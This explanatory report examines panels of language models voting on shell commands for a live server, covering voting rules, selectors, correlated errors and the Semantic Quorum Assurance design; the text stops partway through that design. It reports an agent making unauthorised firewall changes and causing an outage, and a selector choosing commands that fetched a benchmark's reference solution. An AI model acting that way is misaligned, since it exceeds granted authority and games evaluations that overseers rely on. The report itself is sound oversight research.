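# Running shell commands chosen by language models on a real machine

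## What happens when a model's command runs on a real machine?

A language model produces text. If software runs that text as a shell command, the command can delete a file, restart a service, or return a measurement that the next decision depends on. Developers now build this into programming assistants and, more cautiously, into tools that manage servers. A developer can also have several models vote on the command instead of using just one.

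In this report, the host is the real computer, physical or virtual, on which the command runs. The harness is the ordinary software that gives a model information, receives the command it chooses, runs that command and returns the output. A panel is several models, or several runs of one model, that together choose or review a command. Operational state is anything about the host's condition that affects its work, such as its files, running services, settings, permissions and network connections.

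Researchers have mostly done separate studies of voting, agents that use a shell, and checking whether a repair succeeded. Apparently no published experiment has had a panel vote on a freely written shell command, then run the command on a live host and verified the result. Most conclusions about the whole process are therefore inferred from studies of its parts.

### Shells, processes and permissions

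A shell is the program that reads a line such as `df -h /var` and has the computer carry it out. GNU's *What is a shell?*, a page of the manual for Bash (a very common shell on Linux), describes a Unix shell as both a command interpreter and a programming language. It runs the programs installed on the machine and lets a user combine them using variables, conditions and loops. A shell can take commands from a file or a string of text as well as from a person at a keyboard, and a harness relies on this to run a string supplied by the model.

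For most commands, the shell starts a process, a running instance of a program with its own memory. According to the GNU C Library manual, each process has a parent that created it and inherits many of that parent's attributes.

A process also inherits permissions. Every user who can log in has a numeric user ID, every process has an "effective" user ID that determines whose permissions it has, and every file has an ID too. The system decides access by comparing these numbers, according to GNU. Processes descended from a login shell normally keep that shell's IDs, and GNU adds that many operations are open only to a process whose effective user ID is zero, the account usually called root. On Linux, the kernel, the core of the operating system, checks these IDs, according to the manual page *credentials(7)*. The check ignores who wrote the command, so a model's command runs with the permissions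 of whatever account the harness uses, even if that account is root.

A finished command returns its output, which is the text a person would have seen on the screen, and an exit status, which is a number from 0 to 255. Zero means success and anything else means failure. GNU's *Exit Status* explains that success needs only one value, while the other numbers leave room to tell different failures apart. Bash returns 127 when it cannot find the command and 126 when it finds the command but cannot execute it. When a fatal signal ends the process, Bash returns 128 plus the signal's number, so 137 means signal 9. The exit status describes only the command's own run, so a command can succeed without achieving its purpose, such as bringing a website back up.

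### A shell compared with a fixed function

A harness can give a model a catalogue of functions instead of a shell. These functions are often called typed tools because each accepts only certain kinds of input. For example, one might report disk use for a path, and another might restart a named service. If no function in the catalogue deletes files, the model cannot delete files, however it words the request.

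Through a shell, the model can do anything its account is allowed to do, including writing a new program and running it, so there is no fixed list of possible actions. Even the set of commands can change at any time, since a user can save commands in a file and the file becomes a command with the same status as those that came with the system.

In *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), Mak, Suresh and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University compared agents that had only a Bash shell with agents that had only a catalogue of typed tools. Both kinds ran on the same two models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On 174 tasks in a simulated software company, where the catalogue held 60 tools, the shell-only agents scored 21.8 to 24.5 percentage points higher. On 480 professional analysis tasks in banking, consulting and law, they scored 4.8 to 7.4 points higher. They also used fewer tokens (the units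 of text for which a model's operator pays) on both sets. Neither set involved repairing a production server, so the size of the gain there is unknown. Still, these results help explain why developers give models a shell despite the risk. The researchers recommend a shell where the operator can isolate arbitrary execution, and a fixed catalogue where security or compliance rules require one.

In the same experiment, agents with only a shell combined operations in about 94% of their calls on the company tasks and 96% on the analysis tasks, for instance by looping or by feeding one command's output into another. The median call on the company tasks contained four commands. A panel voting on "one command" may therefore be voting on a small program, and its members can't vote for only some of the parts.

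### The web-server example

One example will serve for the rest of the discussion. A Linux machine serves a website with nginx, a widely used web-server program. The disk that holds `/var`, the directory where such machines usually keep logs and other changing data, is 96% full. The nginx service is failing. A panel of five models may choose one command at a time, and its members have proposed three candidate commands, that is, commands that nobody has yet run:

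- `df -h /var`, an observation command, which reads disk use and should leave the host as it was.
- `systemctl restart nginx`, a state-changing command, which restarts the service.
- A command that deletes old logs, also state-changing, and hard to reverse without a backup.

According to its manual page, *df(1)* (2026), `df` reports the space on the file system that contains the named path. The option `-h` only makes the sizes easier to read. `systemctl` controls the services on many Linux machines. According to *systemctl(1)*, "restart" stops a service and then starts it, or just starts it if it was not running. A restart would therefore briefly take down a service that was still answering some visitors.

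Whether the panel should begin with `df` depends on when the 96% figure was measured. If the figure is an hour old, a fresh reading is worth a round. If the harness took it five seconds ago, running `df` would use a round to get a number the panel already has, when the open question is why nginx fails.

### One round of the loop

A full round, with a panel, goes like this:

1. The harness reads the host's condition and puts it into each model's input: the 96%, the failed service, perhaps the last lines of a log.
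2. Each of the five models proposes a candidate command.
3. The members deliberate. They may see one another's candidates and reasons and revise their own, though a design can leave this step out.
4. The harness applies a stated rule, such as a majority, and selects one candidate.
5. The execution gate authorises the command or refuses it, or asks a person. The gate is a component outside the models, and it alone can have a command run.
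6. The harness hands the string to the shell, and the shell runs it on the host.
7. The harness collects the output and the exit status and returns them to the models.
8. The panel decides again: another command, a stop, or a call for human help.

The model's text first affects the server at step 6, when the command runs. Before then, a bad candidate wastes time and money, but the panel can drop it without having touched the server. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of an agent that people instruct through messaging apps, likewise identifies execution as the stage that turns decisions into privileged system actions. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader point that people can no longer treat language as a harmless interface once it operates the tools.

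Commands that only read the machine's state, such as `df`, also go through step 6. The readings in steps 1 and 7 mostly come from such commands, and a shell runs them the same way it runs commands that change the machine. If an operator wants reads and changes to follow different routes, somebody has to build that into the gate.

The model then uses the result of each command to choose the next one. Failed calls are routine. In the experiment by Mak and colleagues, 7.9% of shell calls on the company tasks failed when the agent had only a shell, and after about three quarters of those failures the next call began with the same command. Using the same command again is often sensible, such as when the agent corrects a mistyped path, but it helps only if the model has understood the failure.

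In the web-server case, the panel could misread the 96% beside `/var` as meaning that `/var` holds too much. `df` reports on the whole file system that contains the path, so if `/var` has no file system of its own, the 96% describes everything on the disk, and most of that may be users' files in some other directory. After this misreading, the panel might delete old logs and, when the figure drops only to 95%, propose deleting newer ones. All five members base their choices on the same text, so a single misreading can affect every vote.

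In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of systems that apply language models to running services, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) stress that an operational action changes both the system and what can be observed when making later decisions. For example, according to the `systemctl` manual, the "status" command shows ten lines of output by default, shortens long ones, and covers only the current or most recent run of a service. Once the panel has restarted nginx, "status" describes the new attempt. Any remaining record of the original failure is in the system's journal, and a panel that has just deleted old logs may have deleted that too. Repeated restarts can also cause a failure. The manual lists "too many restarts" among the causes of the "failed" state, so a loop that restarts a service every time it fails can itself put the service in that state.

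A persistent workspace lets an agent build on its earlier steps, but it can also carry an erroneous intermediate state forward, according to *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work mainly through the command line. Deng and colleagues demonstrate a case in which a basic diagnostic request to OpenClaw led to unauthorised firewall changes, the termination of a service and a complete outage. Each tool call looked justifiable at the time. No attacker was needed, though a single demonstration does not show how often such failures happen.

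### Advice, approval and unattended running

How much harm a misreading does depends on who starts step 6. The model may only suggest a command, which a person then reads and types. It may need approval, in which case the gate shows a person a command such as `systemctl restart nginx` and waits for a yes or no. Or the loop may run unattended, with only software applying the rules at the gate. The command can be the same in all three cases, but a person who types it has a chance to notice that the 96% refers to the whole disk. An approver has that chance only if the request shows enough of the evidence, and a line that chains four commands takes more reading than a restart.

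The survey by Zhao and colleagues uses a finer scale, ranking a system by the strongest thing it does without a new human decision. Level 0 covers offline analysis of supplied data. At level 1, the copilot, the system recommends and a human executes. At level 2, the read-only investigator, the system chooses its own queries but changes nothing. At level 3, the supervised operator, it prepares or executes a bounded action that a human has explicitly approved. Zhao and colleagues also call for a preview and a means of rollback at this level. At level 4, the bounded closed loop, the system detects and investigates, then carries out reversible actions that humans have approved in advance, within fixed limits and with a kill switch.

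Advice, approval and unattended running correspond to levels 1, 3 and 4. Level 2 is a useful mixture. In the example, the panel could run `df` unattended but leave the restart to a person.

Zhao and colleagues used this scale to audit 22 language-model systems for operating services, with a search that ended in August 2026. They graded each system on what it had done in evaluation, not on what its designers intended. Fourteen were copilots, six were read-only investigators, and none was a supervised operator. The other two could change the services they operated. Nissist carries out mitigation steps that its predefined tooling supports and passes the rest to an engineer. The evidence for it is a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. STRATUS repairs faults autonomously and can roll back its changes, but its developers tested it on interactive benchmarks. Neither system has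 a controlled comparison of outcomes in production.

The audit contains one voting panel, mABC, in which agents with different roles vote on the cause of a failure. It sits at level 1 because its output is advice, and adding more agents would not raise its level.

It seems odd that the audit found no systems at level 3, since asking a person first is the obvious compromise. This is partly because the audit leaves out general coding agents. Bin and colleagues name four of these, Claude Code, Codex CLI, Aider and Gemini CLI, and find that command execution, approval and sandboxing (running commands in a confined environment) recur across the group.

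### How common direct shell access is

Agents of this sort are now common in programming. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an estimate that 22.2% to 28.7% of 128,018 projects on GitHub, the code-hosting site, already use coding agents. It also cites the 2026 Stack Overflow survey of more than 30,000 developers, in which Claude Code (66%) and GitHub Copilot (59%) led among such agents. These figures don't show how common direct shell access is, and some of the agents run in a vendor's cloud environment rather than on the developer's own machine. But Mak and colleagues list Claude Code and Codex CLI among the products built around a shell, along with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which uses GitHub Copilot's command-line tool, so direct shell access is probably widespread in coding.

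Bilal and colleagues reviewed 185 records of published research on operations work, up to 28 August 2026. They found comparatively strong evidence for systems that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence as systems approach configuration changes and closed-loop control. Zhao and colleagues recommend that operational tools expose separate read, test and write operations instead of unrestricted commands, and both write-capable systems in their audit work within a restricted set of actions. An unattended five-model panel with an open shell on the web server would have more authority than any of the 22 systems in that audit.

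## How do several models settle on one command?

The harness can run only one command string at a time, so a panel of five models needs a rule that turns five proposals into one. A panel has reached consensus when it satisfies its stated rule. The same five votes can lead to restarting the web server under one rule, reading its disk under another, and doing nothing under a third.

### The voting rules

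Say that a panel has n members, that each member proposes one candidate command, and that v(c) is the number of members who propose candidate c. The usual rules are:

- Plurality picks the candidate with the largest v(c), however small that number is.
- Majority picks c only if v(c) > n/2.
- A two-thirds rule picks c only if v(c) ≥ 2n/3, and unanimity only if v(c) = n.
- Confidence-weighted voting has each member i state a confidence pᵢ, between 0 and 1, along with its proposal. The score s(c) is the sum of pᵢ over the members who propose c, and the highest score wins.

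In a panel of five models, two votes can be enough for a plurality, while a majority takes three, a two-thirds rule takes four, and unanimity takes five. Plurality and confidence weighting nearly always produce a winner. The stricter rules often leave the panel without one, which an operator may prefer when a wrong command would do more harm than a delay.

A panel can also leave the choice to a separate model, called a selector. The selector reads the record of the session so far, h, and the candidate commands, then returns one of the candidates: c* = S(h, c₁, …, cₙ). It can choose a command that only one panel member proposed.

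### The vote on the web server

Suppose the five members looking at the nginx server propose the following:

| Member | Candidate command | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | `df -h /var` | 0.60 |
| B | `df -h /var` | 0.60 |
| C | `df -h /var/` | 0.60 |
| D | `systemctl restart nginx` | 0.95 |
| E | `systemctl restart nginx` | 0.90 |

Three of the five models propose checking disk space, but model C adds a slash to the end of the path. If the harness compares exact strings, it counts two votes for `df -h /var`, two for the restart and one for `df -h /var/`. If it treats the two spellings as one command, the disk check wins three to two.

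| Rule | Exact strings | Equivalent commands grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | tie, 2–2–1 | read the disk, 3–2 |
| Majority | no consensus | read the disk |
| Two thirds | no consensus | no consensus |
| Unanimity | no consensus | no consensus |
| Confidence-weighted | restart, 1.85 against 1.20 and 0.60 | restart, 1.85 against 1.80 |

If the harness weights votes by confidence, it restarts the server even after grouping the spellings, because the two votes for restarting total 0.95 + 0.90 = 1.85 and the three for reading total 3 × 0.60 = 1.80. Reading would have won by 1.86 to 1.85 if A had written 0.66 instead of 0.60. The models generate these numbers as text, and one model's 0.60 may mean the same as another's 0.80. The rule therefore works only as well as stated confidence matches actual accuracy, which an operator would have to measure.

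The tie in the first row is also easy to mishandle. Python's `max` function returns the first of several equal items, so a harness that uses it without a rule for ties would run whichever of the two leading candidates came first in its list, perhaps because the model that proposed it answered faster.

### When are two commands the same?

The harness could strip the final slash for `df`, but it can't do this for every program. `rsync`, a common copying program, copies the directory itself when the source path has no final slash, and only the directory's contents when it has one.

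Equivalence can also depend on the host. `systemctl start nginx` and `systemctl restart nginx` have much the same effect only while nginx is stopped. `df -h /` and `df -h /var` report the same file system unless `/var` has one of its own. Even in principle, no program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave alike. This applies to shell commands too, because the shell is a programming language.

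Designers therefore use approximations, such as comparing the structure of the code while ignoring names and layout, or running the candidates and comparing what they do. Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Voting*, compared several such methods on short programming problems, sampling 50 candidate programs per problem from Google's Gemini models. Their baseline ran each program on generated test inputs, discarded any that failed on even one, and grouped the rest by identical output. With one of the models, the largest group was correct on 75.0% of problems. Grouping by code structure raised this to 95.7%, and grouping by behaviour, with failures kept as part of the record, raised it to 98.8%.

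The rule for counting votes mattered far less. Across 18 combinations of model, reasoning setting and problem set, Jiang and colleagues found no significant difference between their rule and two others that used the same records of behaviour. Even the best vote gained little over taking the first valid program from that model without a vote, which was right on 97.0% of the same problem set.

Comparing candidates by their behaviour means running them, which is harder for shell commands than for short functions. The result of a restart depends on the state of the whole machine, so the operator would need a copy of the server with the same full disk and the same broken nginx. Running all the candidates on the real host would make the vote pointless, because the vote is meant to decide which command runs there.

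Comparing commands by how similar their text is takes less computation, but it is dangerous because one extra character can change what a command does. `rm -r /var/log/old` deletes one directory, but with a space before `/old`, it deletes all of `/var/log` and then tries to delete `/old`. If the harness treats two equivalent commands as different, the panel loses a vote or a round, but if it treats two different commands as equivalent, it may run something that most members did not propose. So it seems best to group only commands that become identical under a short, tested list of rewriting rules, and to count all others as different.

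Even when commands are grouped correctly, the system still has to choose one exact command from the winning group to run. Jiang and colleagues choose the shortest program in that group. I would not do the same for shell commands grouped more loosely than theirs, since a shorter command may lack a safeguard such as the `-i` option of `rm`, which asks before each deletion.

### A fixed menu or free text

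A fixed menu avoids most of the problem of deciding which commands are the same, because whoever wrote the menu has already decided. The harness might offer "1: read disk use for `/var`; 2: restart nginx; 3: delete logs older than 30 days; 4: none of these", and count how many models choose each number. A menu lacks the flexibility that made a shell attractive, though. If nginx is failing because of a typo in its configuration, none of these options would reveal it.

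If each model votes by writing out a command, the votes may scatter across different strings. Mak and colleagues found that agents often chain several commands in one call. Two models with the same plan would seldom write such a chain identically. To work around this, a harness can first collect the written commands, remove duplicates and number the rest, and then have every model vote for a number. Each vote then counts toward one exact string, though two near-identical candidates can still split the vote.

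### Discussion before the vote

Members can also talk before they vote. Hachalli Karanam and Kennady (2025), in *Multi-Agent LLM Committees for Autonomous Software Beta Testing*, built committees of up to four models that test web applications through a browser. The action type comes from a menu of five: go to an address, click, fill in a field, scroll, or report. The details, such as which button to click, are free text. Each turn has three rounds:

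1. Each member gets a screenshot, the goal, a persona such as "online shopper", and the history. It independently proposes an action with a confidence and a short reason.
2. Each member reads all the proposals and reasons, and may keep or change its own. Roughly 20% of proposals changed at this point.
3. The harness adds up the confidences behind each action and runs the one with the highest total. Three members at 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 give their action 2.4.

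Members answer independently in the first round so that they don't simply follow whichever one answers first. In the third round, Hachalli Karanam and Kennady deliberately let one confident member overrule several unsure ones. One member with a confidence of 0.95 would beat three that agree with a confidence of 0.30 each.

A single agent completed 78.0% of tasks, while committees of two, three and four completed 100.0%, 95.3% and 91.7%. Adding members beyond two did not help, though the decline may be noise, since the experiment had 60 runs across the four sizes. The runs listed for the separate experiments add up to at least 117, but the stated total is 84, so the counts are inconsistent unless some runs were used in more than one experiment. Committees could also mix models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, so part of the gain may come from adding a better model rather than from the vote.

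The paper also reports 100% agreement on the final action for every committee. The algorithm returns the highest-scoring action even when the members disagree, so they may not all have proposed it. The researchers did most of the testing on a shop they had built for the purpose, where a wrong click does little harm. The result is evidence that a committee can choose better clicks, but only indirect evidence about shell commands.

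### A selector that picks among candidates

Two studies of terminal agents are closer to the server case because their candidates are shell commands. In both, a generator model proposes N candidates from the same history at every turn, a selector chooses one before anything runs, and the harness discards the others. Both studies took their tasks from benchmarks that check the result automatically, and neither used a live production host.

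*Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) used a small model, TMAX-9B, to generate commands. It solved 50.00% of tasks in the TerminalBench-Lite test set when it ran its first proposal each time, and 68.03% when GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, chose among eight candidates. The small model had already been producing useful commands but often ran others.

When TMAX-9B chose from its own list, the result was 49.32% with four candidates and 51.02% with eight, about the same as no selection. More candidates don't help much if the selector can't tell which is better. The way of asking also matters. Kang and colleagues compared three:

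- Listwise selection shows all the candidates at once and takes one call.
- Pointwise selection scores each candidate alone, so eight candidates take eight calls.
- Pairwise selection compares every pair and ranks candidates by their wins, weighted by margin. Eight candidates make 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs.

Pairwise selection got the small model to 54.76%, but the selector generated about 126,000 tokens per run, compared with 600 for listwise selection. Training the selector on GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons raised this slightly to 57.14%. In a separate review of the trained selector, 67.4% of the remaining clear errors concerned what a command would do or whether it could run in the current environment, which is also what a panel on a real server most needs to get right.

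Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, tested larger generators on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with four attempts at each. Two stronger models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, served as selectors. These are the averages over both:

| Generator | No selection | Best of 4 | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon-375B | 73.3% | 77.9% | 76.7% |
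| Qwen3.6-35B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 55.2% |

The agents also needed about 40% fewer turns with four candidates and about 50% fewer with eight, but they used between 3.6 and 8.7 times as many output tokens. It isn't clear that the gains justify the extra tokens. Kimi-K3 alone scored around 88% in public results with a different harness, well above either pairing, so an operator who can afford to use it as a selector might do better to let it write the commands.

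The selectors were told to pick the candidate most likely to make real progress. Compared with a random pick from the same candidates, they chose edits, tests and package installations more often and read-only commands less often. This worked on the benchmark, where an agent that keeps reading files can run out of room. On the web server, the same instruction could make the selectors favour the restart before anyone knows why nginx is failing, so an operator would probably want to reword it.

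Bhandari and colleagues also print the candidate lists for several turns, so readers can work out what a vote would have chosen. In one task the agent had to merge user records and label conflicting values `source_a`, `source_b` and `source_c`. Six of eight candidates used the right labels, so a vote that grouped candidates by their labels would have chosen correctly. Kimi-K3 instead chose a candidate that used `a`, `b` and `c`, because that candidate both wrote and ran the script. The script crashed. The agent repaired it and checked the report against its own wrong labels, and Kimi-K3 accepted the submission. The attempt failed, though the agent without a selector had passed all four times.

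The opposite happened in another task. A compile command had just failed with "not found" although the file existed, and five of eight candidates ran the same command again. A plurality vote that grouped those five would have repeated the failure. Kimi-K3 picked a candidate that checked the file's permissions and the program's version, and the attempt later passed. Two cases can't show which method is better overall, but they do show that counting helps when most proposals are right and repeats the mistake when most share one, while a selector can err in either situation.

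A selector can also choose a command that makes progress by taking an improper shortcut. On one ambiguous task, the selector picked a command that tried to reach the benchmark's public repository, then others that downloaded the repository and read the reference solution. A judge model flagged shortcuts of any kind in only 17 of 2,300 passing attempts, and selection did not significantly raise the rate.

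### Do the models converge at all?

Discussion until everyone agrees may never end, whereas a vote count always does. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested discussion on a simple task in which groups of 4, 8 or 16 models tried to settle on one whole number from 0 to 50. Each model started with a random number and had no reason to prefer any outcome. In every round, each model proposed a number with a justification, read the others' proposals and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The result counted as a valid consensus only if all members then held the same number and one of them had started with it.

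In 600 games without hostile members, 41.6% ended in valid consensus. Most failures were timeouts. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of games and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of games and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. For the 14B model, warning that hostile members might be present lowered the success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none.

Both models are small by today's standards, and stronger ones may well do better. But a command is harder to agree on than a number, because there are many ways to write one and reasons to prefer some over others. A design that allows one or two rounds of discussion and then counts votes can't stall for 50 rounds if it also sets a deadline for each answer.

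### Agreements that do not last

Acting as soon as a majority appears could save the harness time, but it is risky. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three models answer a mathematical problem with 17, 17 and 13. After they exchange their reasoning, the first model finds an error and changes its answer to 13, which becomes the new majority. A harness that acted on the first majority would have returned the wrong answer.

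The remedy has two settings, α and β. At least α models must give equivalent answers, and the same answer must keep that support for β consecutive rounds. With three models and α = 2 on school-level mathematics problems, accuracy was 85% when the system stopped at the first agreement (β = 1) and about 98% when the agreement had to last two rounds (β = 2). Requiring three or four rounds did not raise accuracy further, and the average time per problem rose from 4.8 seconds at β = 1 to 9.7 seconds at β = 4.

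Ruan and colleagues also prove that answers never get worse from round to round, but the proof assumes that a model which reads several answers always produces one at least as good as the best of them. They tested this assumption by pairing a strong model with a weak one. The weak model changed 64 of 100 answers on one test and its accuracy rose from 43% to 79%, while the strong model changed only one answer. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the assumption always holds, and a confident wrong argument could presumably lead a panel to a worse answer.

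Suppose the panel votes three to two to run `df` on the server. One member then points out that the harness measured the 96% five seconds ago, and all five switch to reading nginx's log. Acting on the first vote would have wasted a round. If that vote had been for the restart, acting on it would have interrupted the visitors nginx was still serving, and no later vote could undo that. One sensible design would run a read-only command on the first majority but require a state-changing command to keep its majority for a second round.

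Delay is also a problem because the host keeps changing during the discussion. On hard mathematics problems, the slowest of three models took an average of 370.6 seconds per round, while the fastest took 5.8. After two rounds at the slowest model's pace, a disk reading taken at the start would be more than twelve minutes old. The harness should repeat the reading before running a command that depends on it.

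### Ties, abstentions and timeouts

Members should be able to vote for none of the candidates, so that a model that rates them all as bad doesn't have to support one. The rule must then specify whether a majority means most of the votes cast or most of the panel. If two of five members abstain or fail to answer in time, and the others vote two to one for the restart, the restart has a majority of the votes cast but only 40% of the panel. For commands that change state, it is safer to require three of the five members to vote in favor.

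When no candidate meets the rule, the harness has three reasonable options. One is to do nothing, which is the right default when the leading candidate is a deletion. On a failing server, though, doing nothing may leave the site down and let the disk keep filling.

The harness can run another observation command if the members disagree about something a command can measure. In the worked vote, that means running `df` or reading nginx's log, depending on how old the 96% figure is. The harness should limit the number of these extra commands, or a divided panel could keep running them indefinitely. It should also record each round without consensus, since omitting them would inflate the success rate.

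The system can also ask a person to decide when the models disagree. Wu and Hsieh (2026) did this in *Closing the Auto-Research Loop*, with a system that improves search ranking for an online travel company. Three models from different developers vote with equal weight on which idea to try next and on whether to keep or revert a code change. Each gives a short reason for its vote, and when they disagree on the direction, a human scientist reads the reasons and decides. Wu and Hsieh report that this happened on a small fraction of calls. They used a single model for routine work such as writing code and scheduling jobs because they saw no benefit there that would justify three times the cost. Their results come from single runs of the whole system, so they can't show how much the vote itself contributed. For the web server, the person would need to see the exact candidate commands, the vote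 count, the models' reasons and how old the readings are.

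## Does agreement among models make a command safer to run?

Agreement among models makes a command safer to run only if the models make different mistakes. A vote among three models stops a dangerous command when two of them notice the danger, but it adds no protection over a single model when all three miss it.

### What independent votes would achieve

He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, had a single model check the changes that it had itself proposed to cloud systems. It approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes and rejected 8.7% of the safe ones. Suppose that three reviewers (panel members that approve or reject a command another model proposed) all have these error rates, and that they err independently. If p = 0.185 is the chance that one reviewer approves an unsafe command, the chance that the panel approves it is:

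- 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 9.0% if the panel needs a majority
- p³ = 0.6% if it needs unanimity

Requiring unanimous approval also blocks more safe commands. If each of the three reviewers has a q = 0.087 chance of wrongly rejecting a safe command, unanimity blocks it 1 − (1 − q)³ = 23.9% of the time. A majority rule wrongly rejects only 2.1% of safe commands, so it does better than a single reviewer on both safe and unsafe commands.

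How much wrongly rejecting safe commands matters depends on how rare unsafe commands are. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 proposed commands are unsafe. A single reviewer would approve about four of them and reject 85 safe commands. A majority of three would approve about two and reject 21 safe commands. Requiring all three to approve would let through only about one unsafe command in every eight such batches, but it would reject 234 safe commands in each batch, including some needed for repairs if the server is already failing.

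The reasoning behind such figures goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters err independently and each is right more often than wrong, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. Language models are right more often than wrong on many tasks, but their errors are not independent.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Let Fᵢ be 1 if reviewer i misjudges a command and 0 if it does not. The correlation between the errors of reviewers i and j is

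ρᵢⱼ = Cov(Fᵢ, Fⱼ) / √(Var(Fᵢ) · Var(Fⱼ))

The correlation ρ between two reviewers' errors is 0 when they err independently and 1 when they err on exactly the same commands. If both have error rate p, the probability that they err together is p² + ρp(1 − p). At p = 0.185, both err on 3.4% of commands if ρ = 0, 11.0% if ρ = 0.5 and 18.5% if ρ = 1.

With three reviewers, the result also depends on how shared errors are distributed among them. In a simple case, all three give the same verdict on a random half of the commands and judge the other half independently, so every pairwise correlation is 0.5.

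| Three reviewers | Unsafe commands approved | Safe commands rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, independent errors | 9.0% | 2.1% |
| Unanimity, independent errors | 0.6% | 23.9% |
| Majority, ρ = 0.5 | 13.8% | 5.4% |
| Unanimity, ρ = 0.5 | 9.6% | 16.3% |
| Either rule, ρ = 1 | 18.5% | 8.7% |

Correlation between reviewers weakens the unanimity rule most. At a correlation of ρ = 0.5, requiring unanimous approval lets through about fifteen times as many unsafe commands as it would with independent reviewers, and it still rejects nearly twice as many safe commands as a single reviewer.

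Real models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined two large sets of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 71 models and one from 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first set, while random picks among the wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. In the second set the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of accurate models, even when different companies had built them. If the members of a panel write their own commands, two that misdiagnose nginx's failure may well propose the same wrong repair, and the harness then counts two votes for it.

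*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) directly measured the correlation ρ for models that judged which of two responses was better. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average correlation of 0.21. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91 to 93% each, but their average correlation was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Their majority was right on 93.3% of the pairs, barely more than a typical member. On a second set of pairs, from a safety dataset, the three models averaged 71% individually, and their majority was right on 68%.

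A common measure of this loss is the effective number of votes, nₑ = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ̄), where ρ̄ is the average correlation between pairs of reviewers. Five reviewers with ρ̄ = 0.56 count as about 1.5 independent votes, and adding more reviewers with the same average correlation can't raise that above 1/ρ̄, or about 1.8. The formula describes how much averaging the votes reduces noise, but, as Hossain and colleagues warn, it does not predict the accuracy of a majority.

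Models can also be wrong when they all agree. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label how two sentences relate, for example whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and about one in eleven of those unanimous answers was wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, almost none would have been wrong. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of all items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from independent voters. Giving more weight to the better judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and independent voters. The answers counted as correct were the majority choices of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings.

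Correlated votes can still help. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shops. The panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes, but it did better than any single judge in it. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding another family helped more than adding another prompt for the same one. Hossain and colleagues found no advantage in mixing families among the strongest models, where judges from different companies correlated about as much as three versions of Google's Gemini.

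Mixing strong models with weak ones did reduce correlation in the experiment, where a strong and a weak judge correlated at only 0.07. But the weak judges were also less accurate. Adding five small judges to six strong ones doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.88 to 3.83, yet the mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest models alone. On the safety pairs, the mixed panel came out ahead, with 71.3% right.

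None of these judges reviewed shell commands. To measure ρ for a particular panel, an operator would need every member to vote on a set of commands with known outcomes. The average correlation alone may mislead, because when a few members share a blind spot, it can fall even as the majority's decisions get worse. Reading the individual cases in which several members approved a harmful command would therefore also be useful.

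### What Paxos and Raft guarantee

"Consensus" has an older meaning in computing that can make people expect too much from agreement among models. Many databases keep the same data on several machines, and protocols such as Paxos and Raft keep the copies identical. In Raft, a leader machine proposes the next entry in a shared log of commands. Once a majority of the machines have stored the entry, it is final, and every machine applies the log in the same order. Any two majorities share at least one machine, which prevents two different commands from taking the same place in the log, even if some machines crash.

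Other protocols tolerate Byzantine members, which may behave arbitrarily and send different messages to different machines. To tolerate f of them, the usual designs need at least 3f + 1 members and 2f + 1 signatures on each decision. Among 3f + 1 members, any two groups of 2f + 1 share at least f + 1 members, at least one of which is not Byzantine. A panel of five could tolerate one Byzantine member by this standard.

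In all these protocols, a machine's vote confirms that it has received a valid entry, without any judgment of what the entry would do. He and Yu point out that if an agent proposes `rm -rf /backups/active/*`, the protocol will delete the backups everywhere. Engineers call Raft "safe" because machines never apply conflicting commands, but an operator who asks whether a command is safe wants to know what it will do to the server.

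### How Semantic Quorum Assurance works

Semantic Quorum Assurance, designed by He and Yu, checks the change itself before anything runs. In their motivating example, an agent has to free space on a backup volume and finds a directory named `active`. The agent takes the name to mean backups still in progress, but the directory holds the only restore points for a production database. The deletion has correct syntax and the agent has permission, so ordinary access rules allow it.

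A proposed change passes through six stages:

1. The proposing agent submits a contract and its evidence. The contract names the resources, the exact operations and the conditions that must still hold afterwards, such as "at least one backup exists". The evidence is a signed record of what the agent observed, what its tools returned and why it wants the change.
2. The control plane, the trusted software that manages the system, gives the contract a consequence score between 0 and 1.
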